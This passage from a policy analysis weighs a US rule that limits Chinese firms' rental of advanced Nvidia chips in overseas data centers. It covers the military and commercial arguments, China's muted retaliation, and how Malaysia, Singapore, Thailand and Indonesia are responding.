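The rule removes only part of the inconsistency. BIS still treats rentals of Blackwell chips more leniently than sales, and its license requirement doesn't cover rentals inside the United States.

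### Military uses

Supporters also argue that rented chips could strengthen China's military. Tan notes that the Pentagon uses the same chips for work on automated targeting. Feith cites Israel's 2025 strikes on individual Iranian commanders and nuclear leaders as an early example of the precise warfare that AI could make more common.

There is little public evidence that the Chinese military rents chips abroad. INF Tech denies doing military research, and the 11 state-linked entities that sought American technology through foreign clouds may not have obtained large clusters. Feith cites a Reuters report about two universities close to the People's Liberation Army, but those universities bought servers rather than renting them. A military laboratory would also have good reason not to put secret data on servers in a foreign data center.

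An indirect route seems more likely, in which a commercial developer trains a general-purpose model on rented chips and publishes the weights, and the military downloads them. Restricting rentals could delay such models, but it would delay their civilian uses just as much. The strength of the military argument therefore depends on how useful general-purpose models are to armed forces, which is hard to judge from the list of known renters.

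### Who gains and loses commercially

American AI developers would gain from weaker Chinese competition. Tan reports the argument that cheap access to American computing power lets Chinese companies catch up sooner and take customers from the American firms that spent billions developing the technology. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Moonshot and DeepSeek for those customers, so any support they give the restriction also serves their business.

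The protection is limited because many Chinese models are open-weight. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2026) reports that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. A Singaporean company that runs the model on 10,000 B200s for its own users is not a Chinese customer, so the limit on Chinese companies' computing power would not normally apply. Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen expect the rule to help American labs widen their lead, but they also find that the worldwide spread of American chips helps Chinese models reach more users.

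Nvidia has the opposite interest. According to Tan, it contends that broad access to American computing power ties foreign developers to American technology. It would also benefit from large chip sales. The Institute for Progress had forecast that rented compute would grow by 1.8 million H100e in 2027, equal to about 720,000 B200s. The hardware would cost about $39 billion at the roughly $54,000 per chip that Datasection paid for its Osaka servers.

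Nvidia and its server partners would lose that money only if nobody else bought the chips, and while demand exceeds supply, other customers would probably buy most of them. Oracle's loss is easier to identify, since Tencent had reportedly agreed to pay it about $7 billion over five years.

Nvidia is probably right that Chinese developers depend on its technology. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips after it failed to complete a training run on Huawei's. But Beijing can limit that dependence whatever the developers prefer. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing approved some foreign chips only if the buyers also bought Chinese ones, and they conclude that selling H200s to China has not changed its push for self-reliance.

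Feith objects to measuring success by Nvidia's share of the Chinese market. Other American companies sell cloud services, models and applications, and chips that improve Chinese versions of those products could cost these companies more than Nvidia earns from selling the chips. Nobody has published an estimate comparing the two.

### Whether to wait

Some opponents would keep the restriction in reserve. Tan presents the argument that Washington could cut off cloud access quickly if Chinese AI became more threatening, but could do so only once, so acting too early would give up the threat of a cutoff for a small gain.

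Waiting also weakens the threat, because Chinese chips are improving. Tan acknowledges that American leverage is already declining. Beijing has pushed its companies toward domestic chips, and it showed little enthusiasm when Washington offered H200s.

Waiting would have made Washington's threat of a cutoff stronger but harder to carry out. In the Institute for Progress's forecast, Chinese companies would have been renting 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027 instead of about 1 million, so they would have had more to lose. But they would also have trained models on those chips in the meantime, and the extra chips would already have been in data centers, where BIS's legal authority is weaker than it is over new shipments.

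The US could also revisit the decision, because BIS reviews rentals case by case. BIS could approve more rentals after a concession from China and fewer after a provocation.

Supporters argue that closing the channel now would give the US more bargaining power. Tan explains that the Trump administration secured access to Chinese rare earths partly by suspending an expansion of its export controls. If Chinese companies couldn't rent B200s, they would probably also care more about permission to buy chips slightly better than Huawei's, so the US could get more in return for granting it.

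But using the restriction for bargaining makes it less useful for slowing Chinese AI, because Chinese developers would get the computing power back if Washington allowed the rentals again in return for minerals. President Trump seems willing to trade access to chips, or at least not to rule it out. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, he suggested in a Fox News interview in November that Blackwell sales to China could begin in two or three years, when newer chips have overtaken them.

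### What US agencies can learn from rentals

A Chinese developer that trains a model on an American company's servers may reveal something about its work. Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, but Tan writes that they are technically able to. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from American providers about foreigners abroad. A developer that moves its work to Huawei chips in Shanghai would be harder to observe.

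That argument applies best to Oracle and other American companies, but most of the known deals are with non-American operators such as Datasection, Indosat and Aolani. US agencies may still learn about these operators' customers in other ways, as Michael Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot suggests.

License applications should reveal who rents large clusters, but probably not how a developer trains its models. Tan calls the value of the intelligence an open question that Congress should examine before it closes the channel. Outsiders can't answer it because any good evidence is presumably classified.

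### Would China build better chips sooner?

Opponents warn that the restriction will speed up the development of China's chip industry. Graylin and colleagues argue that Chinese companies have made adapting to US controls a permanent part of how they work, so each further restriction achieves less while still costing American firms revenue and damaging trust. A scholar who advises the Chinese government told The Straits Times that the curbs give China "a window period to grow ourselves".

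Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without facing comparable export controls. In this view, Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and relaxing the controls would only help it build one.

The examples show that Beijing doesn't need American restrictions to pursue self-reliance, but the restrictions may still make a difference. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began moving money from Nvidia to Chinese suppliers soon after the November rule. Investors expected a similar shift. On 17 November shares in SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 9%, while those of the developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

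More money can't quickly produce more chips, however, because SMIC has almost no spare capacity. In 2027 the extra orders will probably raise prices more than output. Over several years, those orders could pay for new factories and better software.

Forecasts of Chinese progress differ widely. Feith cites an estimate that Nvidia's chips, now five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei has since brought forward its next training chip by nine months. How many it can make depends heavily on access to foreign chipmaking machines. The MATCH Act, another bill before Congress, would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of those machines. If it succeeded, extra demand for Chinese chips would increase their supply much less.

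### Beijing threatens but holds back

China objected within a day. On 17 November its Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, the imposition of US law on other countries (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026)). The Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

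Both ministries said the rule broke understandings between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting critical minerals. The bargain was already under strain because US officials had complained that rare earth magnets were arriving too slowly and in smaller amounts than they expected.

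China has retaliated effectively before. In 2025 a US rule extended export restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted Chinese firms. China responded to the rule, and to US tariffs, with sweeping limits on rare earth exports. The United States then suspended the rule, and China suspended its limits. Tan puts China's share of world magnet production at 93% and says American weapons makers depend on magnets. Before the rule, Rhodium Group wrote in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that China could also use its hold on magnets, batteries and raw materials against American makers of robots and self-driving vehicles. It listed limits on remote access to compute among the US measures that might provoke this.

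This time Beijing did not immediately act on its threat. Xi welcomed Trump warmly in Shenzhen on 18 November, and the Chinese account of their meeting the next day did not mention chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing sees Trump as its best hope of stopping further controls and that restricting rare earths again would put the truce at risk (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*).

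On 24 November China extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these minerals in semiconductors, satellites and military equipment. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and mines 36% of the world's antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

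The extension is a modest concession that lasts only until 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, told VOA that exporters still need licenses and that a separate ban on sales to the US military remains in force (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

Beijing will soon have other chances to respond. The wider trade truce, which includes a pause on additional rare earth controls, expires on 10 January, before data centers with large Chinese tenants must have licenses on 17 February. China could therefore demand lenient licensing as a condition of renewing the truce. In late November, Washington also announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity. If Beijing restricted minerals in January, it might be hard to tell whether it was responding to the tariff or the licensing rule.

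Beijing could also pressure individual companies. Since 1 December, new Chinese investment rules have let the government restrict foreign companies that it believes have harmed Chinese investors. The Russian newspaper Kommersant quotes an academic who thinks Beijing could freeze the assets of companies that carry out US export controls at the expense of Chinese firms. Kommersant's account of the rules does not mention rented chips, and it is unclear whether canceling a lease would count as harm. But a data center operator with business in China would have to consider the risk before evicting a Chinese tenant.

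On 1 December, the Commerce Ministry included the remote access rule in a list of complaints about US policy (Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026)). Beijing has not accepted the rule, though it has put off a response.

### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia has the most to lose among the host countries, and its government quickly decided to comply. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that anyone who wants American chips has to follow American rules, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said that Malaysia would comply.

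Compliance makes economic sense for Malaysia even though it values its Chinese customers. Data centers and cloud services made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, and most of the sector's advanced chips are American. The United States was also the largest foreign investor over that period, with about RM60 billion compared with RM38 billion from China, according to The Straits Times.

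The damage to Malaysia's economy as a whole would probably be small. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower in its worst case, in which data centers are disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction is delayed. The economy grew 5.5% in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The losses would be much more painful in Johor, where most of the Chinese-linked clusters are.

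Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but can help US officials check how companies there use their chips. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 but used 1% of its chips, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Wong was therefore less worried about losing trade that passes through Singapore than about supplies for local companies. The government has asked Washington for "trusted access", and the two sides agreed on 17 November to work on practical arrangements (CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*).

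Local companies can complain that the rules favor American competitors. Singtel, a Singaporean telecommunications company, needs a license for new Nvidia chips even though its AI cloud serves only Singapore. An American competitor could import the same chips and would only have to report them. Singtel expects little immediate effect, since most of its planned capacity is already installed. But the American operator Digital Realty told The Business Times that being American might help it (*US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*).

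### Thailand and Indonesia

Thailand has promised to scrutinize data centers that import advanced chips and to act against any that send them to other countries. Its vice commerce minister, Kirida Bhaopichitr, warned that new projects might be impossible to finish without US approval. The bank OCBC estimates that about 38.4% of Thailand's approved data center capacity is connected to China through its owners, origins or main customers, according to a Thai-language HeadTopics article (2026). The figure covers ordinary data centers as well as AI ones, so it overstates how much capacity the rule could affect.

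Indonesia has been slightly more assertive. Its digital minister, Meutya Hafid, reminded Washington that Indonesia is a friend but also nonaligned, and said its use of the chips broke no international law (The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026)). By 27 November the ministry had decided to form a common position across the government, strengthen oversight of data centers, and negotiate with the United States.

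The second step could go further than the US rule by covering what customers use computing power for. Indonesia is encouraging operators to learn this as well as who their customers are, according to JawaPos' *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026). US suppliers mainly have to establish who the Chinese customers are and how much computing power they get.

None of the four governments has publicly defended Chinese companies' right to rent the chips. They have mostly asked for clear rules and continued supplies for their own companies. Their patience may depend on how soon they get both. In late November Nvidia reportedly told server makers not to deliver orders to any of the four countries while it worked out how to comply (The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* (2026)). The pause also delays operators with no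 Chinese tenants.

### Can data centers find other tenants?

The cost to host countries depends on whether operators can replace their Chinese customers. Replacing customers should be easiest where the chips are already installed, because another developer can use them at once. Datasection has said it could replace a Chinese customer within about a week, but a Singapore company found it hard to attract non-Chinese customers outside the United States.

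Empty or unfinished data centers are much harder to sell. A manager at a Chinese contractor in Thailand said some potential clients had paused projects and some owners wanted to sell their data centers, but that without advanced chips they might not find a buyer (UDN's *美國收緊AI晶片管制 駐泰業者*). The vice president of Thailand's data center association was more optimistic, saying the government had only recently begun allocating electricity to projects, so many operators could still look for other customers before signing contracts with Chinese ones (UDN's *美晶片管制牽動AI布局 泰國資料中心協會*).

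Lenders are already worried. In September the Indonesian neocloud Zankore, which Indosat, Nokia and Nvidia are developing, signed a loan agreement for up to $3.1 billion. Its banks now want to know whether it can legally import and use the chips, and efforts to bring in more lenders have stalled, according to The Jakarta Post's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026). The Straits Times reports that bankers also paused work on a $480 million loan for chips at a Malaysian data center that would serve ByteDance.

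The problem reaches beyond the five countries that need licenses for all advanced chips. Lenders are asking whether the neocloud PaleBlueDot needs a license for a site in South Korea that it intends for the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. Manoj Purush, a lawyer in Singapore, told The Jakarta Post that an operator could lose a major customer and still have to cover construction, interest and the electricity it had reserved.

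American companies are the most obvious replacements for Chinese tenants, since they can import chips into the five countries without a destination license. But on 20 November Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on US companies that build data centers abroad (The Jakarta Post's *Trump vows to punish US firms building data centers abroad* (2026)). If he imposed it, Malaysia could lose both its Chinese tenants and their most likely replacements to US policy.

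### Could host countries turn to Chinese suppliers?

Operators tired of checks and delays might eventually buy Chinese chips instead. Tan reports that some analysts expect this, and warns that Southeast Asia could then also move away from American technical standards and rules for handling data.

Chinese suppliers can't take much of the market yet. They don't make enough advanced chips for their own country, and sending some to Malaysia would worsen the shortage that the rental restriction creates in China. The risk of losing the market to them will grow if Huawei increases production while BIS is still slow to approve exports of American chips to ordinary Malaysian or Indonesian companies. BIS could reduce that risk by approving those exports quickly, without having to approve any Chinese tenants.

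Host countries may adopt Chinese models much sooner than Chinese chips. Rhodium Group thinks many companies and governments like open-weight models because they are cheap and no foreign supplier can revoke access. A restriction that makes American technology seem less dependable could strengthen that preference, even among operators that keep buying Nvidia chips.
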